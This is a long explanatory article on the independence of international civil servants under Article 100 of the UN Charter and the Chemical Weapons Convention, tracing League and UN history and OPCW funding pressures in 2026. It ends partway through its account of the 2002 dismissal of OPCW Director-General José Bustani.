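# The independence of international civil servants and the 2002 removal of the OPCW Director-General

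## What is an international civil servant, and who can appoint or dismiss one?

An international civil servant works for an international organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Health Organization, and owes duties to that organisation, not to any government. In the doctoral thesis *The international civil service*, Tavadian (2024), a lawyer who has worked for the UN and NATO, dates formal recognition of the idea to the League of Nations. The League's 1922 staff regulations made officials answerable to its Secretary-General alone. The UN's founders put a similar rule into Article 100 of the UN Charter, and the drafters of the treaty on chemical weapons copied it.

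In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), led by the United States, dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, three years before his term ended. The OPCW's founding treaty has no clause on dismissal, and in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) the ILO Administrative Tribunal had to decide whether states that appoint the head of an organisation may also remove that person at will.

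### How an international organisation is built

States set up an international organisation by treaty and become its members. They meet and vote in its governing bodies, usually an assembly of all members and a smaller council that meets more often. A permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work under an executive head, usually called the Director-General or Secretary-General.

Tavadian found that international organisations agree on very little about what the independence of international civil servants means. In all of them, the staff come from many countries and work under a governing body of several states. They may not take instructions from a single member state, and no single member state may try to influence them. Beyond that, some organisations forbid practices that are normal in others. Even the shared rules are in tension, because staff must carry out what the member states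 decide together while ignoring what any one of them wants. The two are hard to separate when one powerful state persuades the others to decide as it wishes.

### The OPCW and its three organs

The OPCW is based in The Hague and carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which came into force in April 1997. The states that joined agreed not to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they had. Article VIII of the convention sets up three organs.

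Every member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the principal organ, which normally meets once a year. Any member can request a special session with the support of a third of the membership. The Conference first seeks consensus on matters of substance. If there is none, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" is enough. Abstentions are not counted, so if 120 states attend and 45 abstain, 50 votes in favour carry the decision, even though they come from fewer than half of the states attending.

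The Executive Council is smaller than the Conference and counts votes differently. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members by region for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western European and other states have ten, one seat rotates, and the rest go to Eastern Europe and Latin America. A matter of substance needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal can therefore fail in the Council and pass in the Conference with support from a smaller share of members.

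The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and other staff. Inspectors check what governments have declared about their chemicals and weapons, and verify that they destroy their stocks. If inspectors have doubts about a state's compliance that they cannot resolve with that state, the Secretariat must inform the Council. An honest report can therefore embarrass any member, including those that fund most of the budget.

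The Director-General appoints the staff and supervises the inspectors. Under the headquarters agreement between the OPCW (1997) and the Netherlands, the Director-General also issues the mandate under which an inspection team works. A government that could steer the Director-General would gain some influence over who inspects and on what terms.

### Who pays

Member states share the OPCW's costs according to the UN's budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership between the two organisations. Each state has a legal duty to pay its share, called its assessed contribution. States that possess chemical weapons also pay for destroying them and for the OPCW's verification of the destruction, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty.

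A large contributor can put an organisation under heavy pressure by not paying what it owes, without giving any official an instruction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the two preceding full years, and the Conference can still let it vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. An organisation can run short of money well before that. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November 2026 that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid contributions from the United States. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told the staff that the largest payer had not made its full payment for 2026. The OPCW was at risk of having to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

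### The appointment rule and the missing dismissal rule

Under paragraph 43 of Article VIII, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, "for a term of four years, renewable for one further term, but not thereafter". Neither body can fill the post alone. The candidate must be a citizen of a member state, and nobody can serve for more than eight years.

None of the 51 paragraphs in Article VIII deals with dismissing a Director-General. The drafters set out no grounds for removal and no procedure for hearing charges. They also left open whether the Conference would need a recommendation from the Council to end an appointment, as it does to make one.

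Ordinary staff have much more to rely on. In the staff regulations of the OPCW (2017), in the version that took effect in January 2018, the Director-General may end a contract early on a limited set of grounds:

- the OPCW has to abolish the post or reduce its staff
- the person's work is unsatisfactory
- the person's conduct falls short of the required standard of integrity
- ill health prevents further service
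- facts come to light that would have ruled out the appointment in the first place

Before the Director-General acts on any of these, an advisory board with members from both staff and management must consider the case. A person on a fixed-term contract then gets 60 days' written notice, with reasons. Separate procedures cover discipline and serious misconduct. The Director-General must also end the contract of anyone whose country leaves the OPCW. The Director-General makes the decision in all these procedures, so they give no guidance on how to remove the Director-General.

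Bustani and the OPCW later disagreed about what the gap meant. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's summary of the pleadings, Bustani argued that the drafters had left out a power of dismissal because they did not want a Director-General removed in mid-term, except for a criminal or similar offence. The OPCW replied that the Convention did provide legal grounds and that the Conference was competent to act. Both positions have some merit. Paragraph 19 allows the Conference to consider any matter within the scope of the Convention, including the powers and functions of the Secretariat, and it would be odd if nobody could remove a Director-General who took bribes. But a four-year term gives little security if the body that granted it can end it at any time and for any reason.

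### Why staff cannot sue in national courts

An employee who is unlawfully dismissed would normally go to a local labour court, but international organisations generally have immunity, which means national courts may not hear cases against them. States grant immunity so that the judges of one country, usually the host country, cannot interfere with an organisation that belongs to all its members. In the Netherlands, the OPCW has immunity from legal process for its official activities. The exceptions cover certain claims over vehicle accidents and claims over death or personal injury, but not employment claims.

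Immunity would leave staff with no court to turn to unless the organisation provided one. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, made this point in 1954, reasoning that a UN whose Charter promotes justice could hardly deny its own staff any judicial remedy (Gulati, 2025, *International Administrative Justice*). In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that one material factor in deciding whether a state may uphold an organisation's immunity is whether staff have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar position in 2024.

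The usual alternative is an administrative tribunal, a court that hears employment disputes between an organisation and its staff. Gulati cites estimates of more than 30 such tribunals. The oldest belongs to the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva and continues the tribunal that the League of Nations opened in 1927. It also hears cases against 59 other organisations that accept its jurisdiction and together have more than 58,000 staff. The OPCW accepted its jurisdiction in July 1997.

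### How a case reaches the tribunal, and what the judges can order

Under the *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, the tribunal has seven judges of different nationalities, who normally sit in panels of three. They serve five-year terms, renewable once, and take instructions from nobody. Current and former officials can bring complaints, as can people who inherit an official's rights. Consultants and contractors usually cannot, although Gulati notes that the tribunal has accepted complaints from some of them where the organisation offered no other route.

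The complaint has to concern the official's own terms of appointment or the staff regulations. Disagreeing with how the OPCW read a laboratory result is not enough, but an inspector dismissed for objecting to the reading may have a case.

Officials must first use their organisation's internal remedies. Under the OPCW rules, a staff member has two months to ask the Director-General in writing to review a decision. If that fails, the staff member can appeal to a three-person Appeals Council, which advises the Director-General, who normally takes the final decision. The staff member then has 90 days to file a complaint in Geneva. This procedure makes little sense for a dismissed Director-General, who would be appealing to a council that advises his or her successor.

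If the complaint succeeds, the judges order the organisation to cancel the decision or perform the duty it neglected. Where that is not possible or advisable, they award compensation. Their judgments cannot be appealed, although the tribunal can review or interpret them.

The ILO tribunal has more power over reinstatement than the UN's own tribunals, because its judges decide whether compensation can replace the job. Gulati explains that in disputes over appointment, promotion or termination, the UN may choose to pay compensation instead of taking the person back, and the sum should normally not exceed two years' net base salary. In 2016 UN judges complained that the organisation systematically paid people it had wrongly dismissed and did not consider reinstating them.

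The tribunal gives an executive head limited protection because, under the ILO statute, filing a complaint does not suspend the decision. A dismissed head leaves at once, and the member states can appoint a successor before the tribunal rules. Reinstatement may then require removing the successor.

### Expiry, resignation and dismissal

An executive head can lose the post in more than one way, and the law treats them very differently.

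A Director-General can leave office because the term expires. The OPCW staff rules do not class the end of a contract as a termination, and paragraph 43 does not entitle a Director-General to a second term, which requires a new decision. If the Council treats its recommendation as a matter of substance, it needs 28 votes, so 14 of the 41 members can block a renewal by withholding theirs, without accusing the Director-General of anything. Gulati lists non-renewal among the disputes that tribunals hear, but a complainant would still have to show a breach of the terms of appointment. A Director-General who hopes for a second term therefore has a reason to avoid offending governments during the first.

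The head of an organisation can also resign. The OPCW rules define a resignation as a separation that the staff member initiates, and it formally counts as one even if an ambassador has privately demanded it or threatened to withhold money. Resignation is the most convenient outcome for governments because they need no vote and give no public reasons. It is also the hardest for the official to challenge, because the organisation has taken no decision that a tribunal could cancel, and the official would first have to convince the judges that the resignation was not voluntary.

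Mid-term dismissal is the only one of these in which the organisation itself ends the appointment early. The decision has a date and an author, and may include reasons, so judges can review it against the contract and the treaty. If they find it unlawful and award damages, the organisation pays from its budget, so the states that voted against the dismissal share the cost with those that voted for it.

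## What does Article 100 of the UN Charter forbid, and where does it stop working?

Article 100 binds both UN officials and member states. Under paragraph 1, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from a government or any other authority outside the organisation, and they must avoid conduct that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization". Under paragraph 2, each member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them" in their work.

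The duty on governments is wider than the duty on staff. Paragraph 1 forbids officials to ask for or accept instructions. Paragraph 2 forbids governments even to try to influence officials, so an ambassador who tries breaks it even if the official ignores the attempt.

Staff can also be censured without having followed anyone's instructions. A United Nations study of how the article worked in the second half of the 1980s describes an official who gave colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal. He did not tell them where it came from, and his superiors had not authorised him to share it. The Secretary-General censured him for letting himself become a channel between a delegation and the Secretariat, and he contested the censure before the UN's administrative tribunal.

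### The OPCW's copy

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same two duties in Article VIII. Paragraph 46 binds the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff, and paragraph 47 binds the member states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention changes one phrase of Article 100. UN officials are responsible only to "the Organization", whereas OPCW officials are responsible only to "the Conference and the Executive Council". The difference matters when the pressure comes from a majority of states. A UN official who resists a majority can at least claim to be serving the organisation and its Charter. An OPCW official has a weaker claim, because the Convention makes officials responsible to the bodies in which states vote. Even so, the official answers to the formal decisions of those bodies, not to individual member states.

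### What governments may still do

Both texts prohibit instructions from individual governments and anyone else outside the organisation, but its own governing bodies can still instruct its staff. In June 2018, for example, despite Russia's objections, the Conference told the OPCW's Secretariat to start identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

In his 1961 Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, held that staff must carry out decisions adopted by vote even when some members dislike the result. An official who refused to act until every government agreed would be giving the outvoted minority a veto.

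Governments may also argue their case. Read literally, the ban on seeking to influence staff would cover a polite letter, but nobody applies it that way. Hammarskjöld regularly consulted the national missions to the UN in private. He also set up advisory committees of government representatives for his operations in Egypt and the Congo, and said that much of the guidance he received came from them.

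The UN drew the line between argument and instruction most clearly during a dispute over American staff in the early 1950s. The Secretary-General would accept information from a government about an employee. But he would not dismiss anyone on a government's mere suspicion, or on a conclusion drawn from evidence the government withheld from him, because that would amount to taking instructions. The test, in effect, is whether the official can examine the grounds and reach a different conclusion. By that test, a government may give the OPCW intelligence about a suspected weapons site and press for an inspection, but it may not dictate the inspectors' conclusions.

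Threats are harder to classify. An ambassador who mentions the vote on a Director-General's second term while discussing a draft report is plainly trying to influence the report, but the conversation will usually be private, and the ambassador's government has the right to vote against a second term.

### From the League's staff rules to the Charter

The League of Nations' founding treaty, the Covenant, provided for a secretariat but did not mention its independence. The Allied powers first offered the post of Secretary-General to Maurice Hankey, a British official, who planned for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. The international bureaux of the time similarly relied on officials on loan from governments.

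Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General of the League of Nations, built a staff of mixed nationality under a single head. Arthur Balfour, Britain's member of the League Council, wrote in a 1920 report that members of the Secretariat, once appointed, were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and served only the League. The staff regulations then barred officials from taking instructions from any government.

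Drummond kept the Secretariat out of politics, which made independence easier to maintain. He never addressed the League's Assembly, and in the Council he behaved like the secretary of a committee. He carried confidential messages between governments in dispute but would not act in a controversial case if one side objected. Hammarskjöld traced this restraint to the British civil service, whose members stay out of party politics because ministers take the political decisions.

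The arrangement came under strain when Fascist governments treated their nationals in Geneva as their own agents. Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli Barone, for instance, ran Mussolini's private office at the foreign ministry before becoming an Under-Secretary-General in 1927. The League could do little about this because its ban on outside instructions was a staff rule, which bound officials but not their governments.

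The UN's founders fixed this by putting the rule in a treaty and adding a duty for governments. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States proposed the text at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and the other states accepted it unanimously. Governments also turned down several ideas that would have weakened it:

- a three-year term for the Secretary-General, which they thought too short for someone who had to withstand pressure
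- deputies elected in the same way as the Secretary-General, who would have answered to the states that elected them
- a requirement that a government consent before the UN hired one of its nationals

Later in 1945, the commission that prepared the UN's first sessions considered a proposal to let governments approve members of the Secretariat. The proposal's sponsor argued that governments would trust the Secretariat more if they had approved its staff, and that the staff would still be independent once appointed. Most states thought this would give governments an indirect hold over the Secretary-General.

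The Charter also ended the restraint that had protected Drummond. Article 98 lets the main UN bodies give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council. Anyone with those powers will eventually have to make a decision that one side resents.

### Khrushchev's three heads

In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give military assistance to the government of the newly independent Congo, in consultation with that government. Two months later the president and the prime minister each claimed to have dismissed the other. Different member states backed each side, and the resolution did not settle which one the UN should consult. Andrew Cordier, an American temporarily in charge of the UN operation, closed the airports and the capital's radio station. This hurt Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba,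 whom the Soviet Union supported, more than it hurt the president.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the General Assembly that September that the UN should replace the Secretary-General with three people, representing the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to act together. He later told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". If that is true, a single Secretary-General will always favour one side, and the only fair arrangement is to give each side its own.

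Hammarskjöld conceded at Oxford in May 1961 that international officials have sympathies and ideals like anyone else, but said they can notice these and keep them out of their decisions, as a judge has to. At a press conference two weeks later he said more bluntly that there is no neutral man, but there is "neutral action by the right kind of man".

Hammarskjöld also described how an official can rely less on personal judgment. The official starts from the resolution, then consults the Charter, the general rules of international law and earlier decisions of UN bodies. If these do not settle the question, the official reports back and asks for guidance. If the member states cannot agree on guidance but leave the resolution in force, Hammarskjöld thought that the Secretary-General still had to act, and that anger from one side did not prove bias.

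Khrushchev's argument overlooks that people with loyalties can still apply a rule against their own preferences, and national courts depend on judges doing so every day. His remedy would also have made matters worse, because three heads who had to agree would have brought the Security Council's deadlock into the daily running of the organisation. Each would have owed the job to a bloc, the relationship Article 100 was meant to prevent.

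His argument about the Congo was stronger. Cordier may have closed the airports in good faith to keep order, but his decision still changed who held power, and leaving them open would have done so too. Hammarskjöld's account deals with officials' motives and offers much less guidance when every available choice favours someone.

The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. Judges usually have secure posts, apply fairly detailed law and give reasons that a higher court can check. A Secretary-General has a fixed term, may have only a single vague paragraph to apply, and depends on the parties to the dispute for funding and reappointment. Hammarskjöld asked officials to keep themselves under "the strictest observation", but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

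Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in Africa in September 1961. The member states chose a single successor, U Thant of Burma, who appointed senior advisers from several regions, including a Soviet and an American. This arrangement addressed part of Khrushchev's complaint without giving any bloc a veto.

### A rule without a penalty

A staff member who takes instructions from a government can be dismissed, but the Charter has no matching penalty for the government. A member state can lose its vote in the General Assembly for unpaid dues, but not for putting pressure on staff. The Assembly could in theory expel a state that persistently violated the Charter's principles, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it.

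The OPCW has somewhat stronger formal powers. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can restrict the rights of a state that fails to correct a compliance problem after the Council has asked it to. The Conference did this to Syria in 2021 over the use of chemical weapons. Paragraph 47 is part of the same treaty, so in principle a state could face the same penalty for pressuring the staff, but the Council would first have to act against that state.

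The UN's experience in the 1980s suggests how governments respond when others break the rule. According to the United Nations study, the Secretary-General reported that states were arresting and detaining more UN officials, and that some were interfering in officials' contracts with their organisations. The General Assembly repeatedly asked the Secretary-General to take up the cases personally, using whatever means he had, which left the job of enforcing the states' promise to an official whom those states appoint and pay. The Assembly also reminded the staff to be impartial and to respect local laws.

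### American loyalty checks

The United States seriously strained Article 100 seven years after helping to write it. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed a number of them. Lie also let FBI agents work inside UN headquarters. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to.

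In his lecture, Hammarskjöld said the charges rested largely on inference and affected only a few people. He presented the outcome as a success for the UN because Washington accepted in its procedures that the Secretary-General had to see the evidence and make the decision, but he did not mention the dismissals.

Twenty-one of the dismissed employees went to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in favour of eleven of them in August 1953. It ordered the UN to take four of them back. Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that April, declined, and the tribunal awarded them money instead. The awards for all eleven came to about $180,000.

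The United States opposed payment, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay. In July 1954 the ICJ advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse, because it had set up a real court whose judgments bound the whole organisation, including the Assembly. The UN then paid.

A similar dispute reached the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which later heard Bustani's case. The head of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, had declined to renew the contracts of Americans who would not cooperate with their government's loyalty board. In 1955 the tribunal ruled for four of them. It reasoned that an executive head who helps a government carry out its domestic policy in this way gives up the independence that all international officials must have. UNESCO's governing board challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction, but the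 International Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 1956.

These cases established that judges would protect staff against a decision that originated with a government, even the largest contributor. But the protection came late, as financial compensation. By then, other American employees had seen what could happen to a colleague their government distrusted.

### Officials on loan

A government can avoid such disputes if it keeps control of its nationals' careers from the start. Under a secondment, it lends one of its employees to an international organisation for a fixed time and expects that person back. The commission that prepared the UN's first sessions warned in 1945 that seconded staff could not fully put the international interest first because they depended on their governments for their future.

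Hammarskjöld thought that a limited number of seconded officials did useful work, especially where the UN needed diplomatic or technical experience for a short time. He advised against giving them assignments in which their nationality might embarrass anyone. He expected serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the Secretariat, particularly if their governments did not accept the principle of independence.

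The Soviet Union went much further and sent its nationals to the UN almost entirely on secondment. The case of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen who worked for the UN in New York on a fixed-term contract, tested what that meant for the individual. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. His UN supervisors thought highly of his work and recommended him for a permanent post. Under a General Assembly resolution, staff with five years of good service were to receive "every reasonable consideration" for one, but the UN let his contract run out that December.

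The UN Administrative Tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim in 1984. It treated secondment as a three-party arrangement that the UN and the official could not change without the government's agreement. Yakimetz obtained a review by the International Court of Justice, through a procedure that the General Assembly had created after the loyalty cases. In 1987 the court found, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. The dissenting judges believed that Yakimetz had never received the consideration the resolution promised him.

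The result exposes a weakness in Article 100. Being a party to Yakimetz's original secondment was enough to give the Soviet government influence over whether he kept his UN job. It did not have to tell him what to do at work or tell the Secretary-General to remove him. Other seconded officials could see that someone who broke with their government might also lose their UN job.

There are reasonable arguments for borrowing staff from governments. Organisations need specialists whom only governments employ, and governments will stop lending them if they cannot count on getting them back. The Secretary-General also told member states in 1986 that independence did not necessarily require a permanent post. In his view, staff remained independent as long as they answered only to him and knew that he could protect them from interference and arrest. His argument holds while a contract lasts, but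 that protection does little for someone who will next work for the government they might offend.

The point applies to OPCW staff even when they are not seconded, because the organisation offers no lifelong careers and normally limits service to seven years. Many inspectors have specialised in chemical weapons, and defence ministries and government laboratories are among the few employers that need their skills afterwards.

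### Posts that belong to a country

Under the Charter, the main criteria for hiring staff are efficiency, competence and integrity, and the UN should recruit as widely as possible across the world. Hammarskjöld insisted that this geographical spread was never meant to give each political camp its own representatives.

Some senior posts still pass between nationals of the same country. From 1997 onwards, five French nationals in a row ran UN peacekeeping. The General Assembly had declared in 1980 that no post should belong exclusively to any member state. In 1986 a group of 18 government experts reported that political pressure over appointments had damaged the UN's management of its staff. Some of the group's recommendations would have put the 1980 principle into practice, but according to the United Nations study, those did not win a consensus.

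Article 100 does not prevent a Secretary-General from choosing the best French candidate five times. The problem arises earlier, when the government suggests the names. If everyone expects the post to go to a particular country, that country's foreign ministry can decide who reaches the shortlist, and the person appointed knows they owe the job to the ministry. The ministry has then had some influence over how the office works, even if it never contacts its former colleague again.

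### Control of money

A government that withholds its assessed contribution to affect how staff do their work also breaks the rule against influencing them, but that motive can be hard to establish. In 2002 the US government openly linked its OPCW dues to its push for Bustani's removal by raising the prospect of withholding them. Its motive was less clear in 2026.

*Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist at George Mason University, and 18 other experts had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the problem in September. Their letter, reproduced in full in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), said that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year. That is about a fifth of the OPCW's annual budget, which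 the United States had voted for.

Independent financial advisers to the OPCW had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections, possibly from mid-August, and called this an "unprecedented circumstance". The timing was bad for the OPCW's work in Syria, where its experts had confirmed the discovery of dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons in May and begun supervising their destruction in August. By late September just over half had been destroyed, and the search for others continued.

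Washington seems to have paid some of its dues. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, puts the payment at about 20% of the year's dues. The summary gives those dues as roughly $90 million, apparently because ПРАЙМ confused the American share with the whole budget. Deutsch reported in November that Dallafior had told her staff operational activities would pause in December.

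The State Department told the Post that it supported the OPCW's mission but wanted the best possible results within the budget, and was continually assessing whether the organisation could manage American taxpayers' money responsibly. Erath blames general scepticism in Washington about international organisations. Neither explanation involves a demand about a particular report or member of staff. The cuts also hurt work that the United States has reason to want, including the destruction of the Syrian weapons and support for Ukraine, where Washington has accused Russia of using chemical weapons. On this evidence, the cuts look more like a broad retreat from international bodies than an attempt to control the OPCW's findings.

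The halt in payments can still affect the OPCW's independence. A Director-General who is short of money has to decide which inspections to drop, and has good reason not to offend the government that could restore the funding. Meanwhile, the United States keeps its vote under the two-year rule on arrears.

### Influence without instructions

Article 100 is mainly concerned with governments giving orders and officials obeying them. Researchers have found signs that secretariats favour powerful member states even where there may have been no order.

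Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compared the aid that countries received during their terms with the aid they received before and after. American aid rose by 59% during a term, which is unsurprising if the US government wanted votes. Aid from UN agencies also rose, by 8%, and the increase seemed to come mainly from the children's agency, UNICEF. The United States is a major donor to UNICEF, and when the study appeared, every head of the agency had been American.

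The aid rose when countries joined the Council and fell when they left, so coincidence is unlikely. But the study cannot separate the effect of American money from that of American leadership, or show whether anyone in Washington contacted UNICEF about the aid.

In *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan examined how such influence works in the reforms that the World Bank requires from borrowers. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN had to carry out fewer reforms, and in less sensitive areas. Clark and Dolan found no sign that these countries had traded their votes for American intervention at the Bank. They concluded that the Bank's staff, knowingly or not, designed programmes that suited the United States.

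If they are right, staff can comply with the ban on instructions and still favour a powerful member. The same does not necessarily apply to chemical weapons inspectors, because aid and loan conditions leave a great deal to judgment, whereas a laboratory either detects a nerve agent in a sample or does not. The OPCW's staff have more room for judgment when they decide which sites to visit, which witnesses to believe and how firmly to word a conclusion.

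Tavadian argues that the independence of the international civil service needs redefining, partly because organisations apply the principle inconsistently. He attributes the problem to organisations and officials as well as member states. Organisations weaken their staff's independence when they let governments take part in decisions about hiring, appraisal and dismissal, or fail to provide an independent way to settle disputes. Officials can also weaken it through misconduct. He therefore recommends separate obligations for states, organisations and staff, including some on how states fund the organisation.

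More precise obligations would help most where somebody can enforce them. Staff can already take their organisation to a tribunal, as the loyalty cases showed, so judges could apply a clear rule against letting a government decide a dismissal. Obligations on states would help less, because a tribunal cannot order a government to pay its dues or to stop pressing an official, and stronger enforcement would need the agreement of the governments it would restrain.

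## How was José Bustani removed in April 2002?

The United States spent about three months trying to remove José Bustani. It first asked the government of Brazil, his home country, to recall him, then asked him directly to resign. In March 2002 the Executive Council did not adopt an American motion calling on him to resign. In April the Conference of the States Parties dismissed him, with 48 of the OPCW's 145 members voting in favor.

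### From renewal to a request to resign

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. The Conference renewed his term by acclamation on 19 May 2000, a year before it was due to end, and no member asked for a vote. His second term was to run from 13 May 2001 to 12 May 2005.

Bustani and the OPCW later gave different accounts of this early renewal. In letters reproduced in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), Bustani wrote that the United States had proposed renewing him a year early. The OPCW told the ILO Administrative Tribunal that some states already had doubts about his management and accepted him only because nobody else was standing. If so, they did not voice those doubts, and as late as May 2001 the American representative publicly thanked Bustani for his "tireless work".

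American diplomats began seeking Bustani's removal in late January 2002. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), they approached Brazil together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Bustani wrote that Washington wanted Brazil to recall him as if he were a Brazilian official, and that Brazil called the request inappropriate and said it had no say in his future. He considered the approach a breach of paragraph 47, the OPCW's version of the rule that governments must not try to influence international officials. Approaching Brazil made practical sense, however, because Bustani had spent most of his 36-year career in its foreign service, to which he returned after his dismissal.

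On 18 February an American diplomat told two members of Bustani's office that Bustani had 30 days to leave if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. Bustani wrote to Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, offering to go to Washington for talks. On 28 February the US representative to the OPCW, Donald Mahley, put his government's criticisms to Bustani directly and asked him to resign. The next day the United States told him that it would lobby the governments of all the Council's members.

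Bustani refused to go, arguing that the ban on taking instructions from governments covered an instruction to resign. The argument is a little strained, because a Director-General may resign for any reason, including a government's displeasure. But a request with a deadline and a warning about the official's reputation is hard to describe as mere advice.

Other governments also wanted Bustani to leave. Before the Council met, Britain told him it thought he should step down voluntarily, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament.

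### The Council motion

The American motion came before the Executive Council on 21 March, according to the tribunal, although news agencies dated the vote to 22 March. The motion invited Bustani to tell the member states that he would resign by the end of the month. The Council has no power to dismiss a Director-General, so he could have stayed even if the motion had passed.

Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. It needed 28 of the Council's 41 votes under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), so it fell 11 short. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia voted against it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). That article describes the motion as carried, but the tribunal's judgment is clear that the Council did not adopt it.

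A State Department spokesman said the vote showed that Bustani could no longer lead effectively. Bustani pointed out that the motion had not won even a simple majority of the Council. That was true, but only five governments had voted to keep him.

The United States could not immediately try again in the Council, which cannot reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of all its members agree. Going to the Conference was quicker and proved much easier.

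### Calling the special session

On 22 March the United States asked for a special session of the Conference, the first such request in the OPCW's history. The rules require the Director-General to send such a request to all members and ask whether they agree, so on 25 March Bustani's office circulated the proposal for a meeting about his future.

The request needed support from a third of the 145 members, which meant the United States and 48 others. On 9 April the OPCW announced that enough states had agreed. The session had to open within 30 days of the request and opened on the last possible day, 21 April.

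The Council had drawn up the agenda on 28 March (OPCW, *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session*, 2002). The main item was a "decision related to the tenure of the current Director-General". Bustani complained that the United States had not supplied the explanatory memorandum that should accompany each item, so governments had to decide whether to hold the session without an official statement of the reasons for it. He later argued before the tribunal that the session had not been properly called, but the judges found the procedure correct.

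Both sides also acted outside the formal procedure. Bustani offered to let an independent body investigate him, possibly with the help of the UN Secretary-General, but the United States declined. Mahley later told the Conference about a private offer to Washington on 5 April, under which Bustani would give the post of Deputy Director-General to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if this made the session unnecessary (Acronym Institute, *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*). John Gee, an Australian, held the post at the time.

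Mahley quoted only parts of the document and did not say who had delivered it. If Mahley represented it fairly, Bustani was willing to keep his job by letting one government choose the Secretariat's second most senior official. That would have undermined the independence he was publicly defending. It would also show that an official threatened with dismissal may be tempted to make such concessions.

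### Could the Conference dismiss him?

The OPCW's Legal Adviser thought nobody could remove a Director-General mid-term. He gave Bustani this opinion on 15 March and presented it orally to the Council at the meeting that drew up the agenda. Bustani sent the text to all delegations on the day the session opened, in the *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002).

The Legal Adviser first cited the paragraphs that protect the Director-General from instructions and influence, and concluded from them that member states may not take any action that would endanger the Director-General's independence. He also relied on the lack of any provision in the convention for ending a term early. The Conference could have declined to renew the appointment in 2000 but had renewed it. Bustani's letter of appointment allowed him to end the contract early, but the Legal Adviser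 found no matching right for the OPCW.

The contract supports this opinion better than the rule on influence does. If a contract lets one side leave early but has no such provision for the other, it is reasonable to infer that the other side is bound for the full term. But the ban on influence restrains individual governments, not the Conference, and it is hard to see what the Director-General's responsibility to the Conference means if the Conference can never remove anyone. The opinion went further than Bustani, who accepted that a criminal or similar offence could justify a dismissal. The Legal Adviser also worked under Bustani.

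The United States and 24 other states sponsored the proposal to dismiss Bustani, relying on the Conference's broad powers under paragraph 19 of Article VIII. Their text, in the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), gave one reason for dismissal, which was that "lack of confidence" in him had put the OPCW and the convention in jeopardy.

Mahley told the Conference that no international organisation can thrive unless its members support its management, and that removal was the only remedy left. He also said that the United States did not intend to create a precedent. But the next group of states that wanted to remove a Director-General could also use paragraph 19.

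A loss of confidence is also an unusual ground for dismissal because governments that want a Director-General to go can create it themselves by announcing that they no longer trust him. Ben Bradshaw, a British minister, told Parliament after the vote that Bustani had clearly lost the confidence of a "significant number" of Council members, according to Hansard (2002). Britain had therefore concluded that someone else should lead the OPCW.

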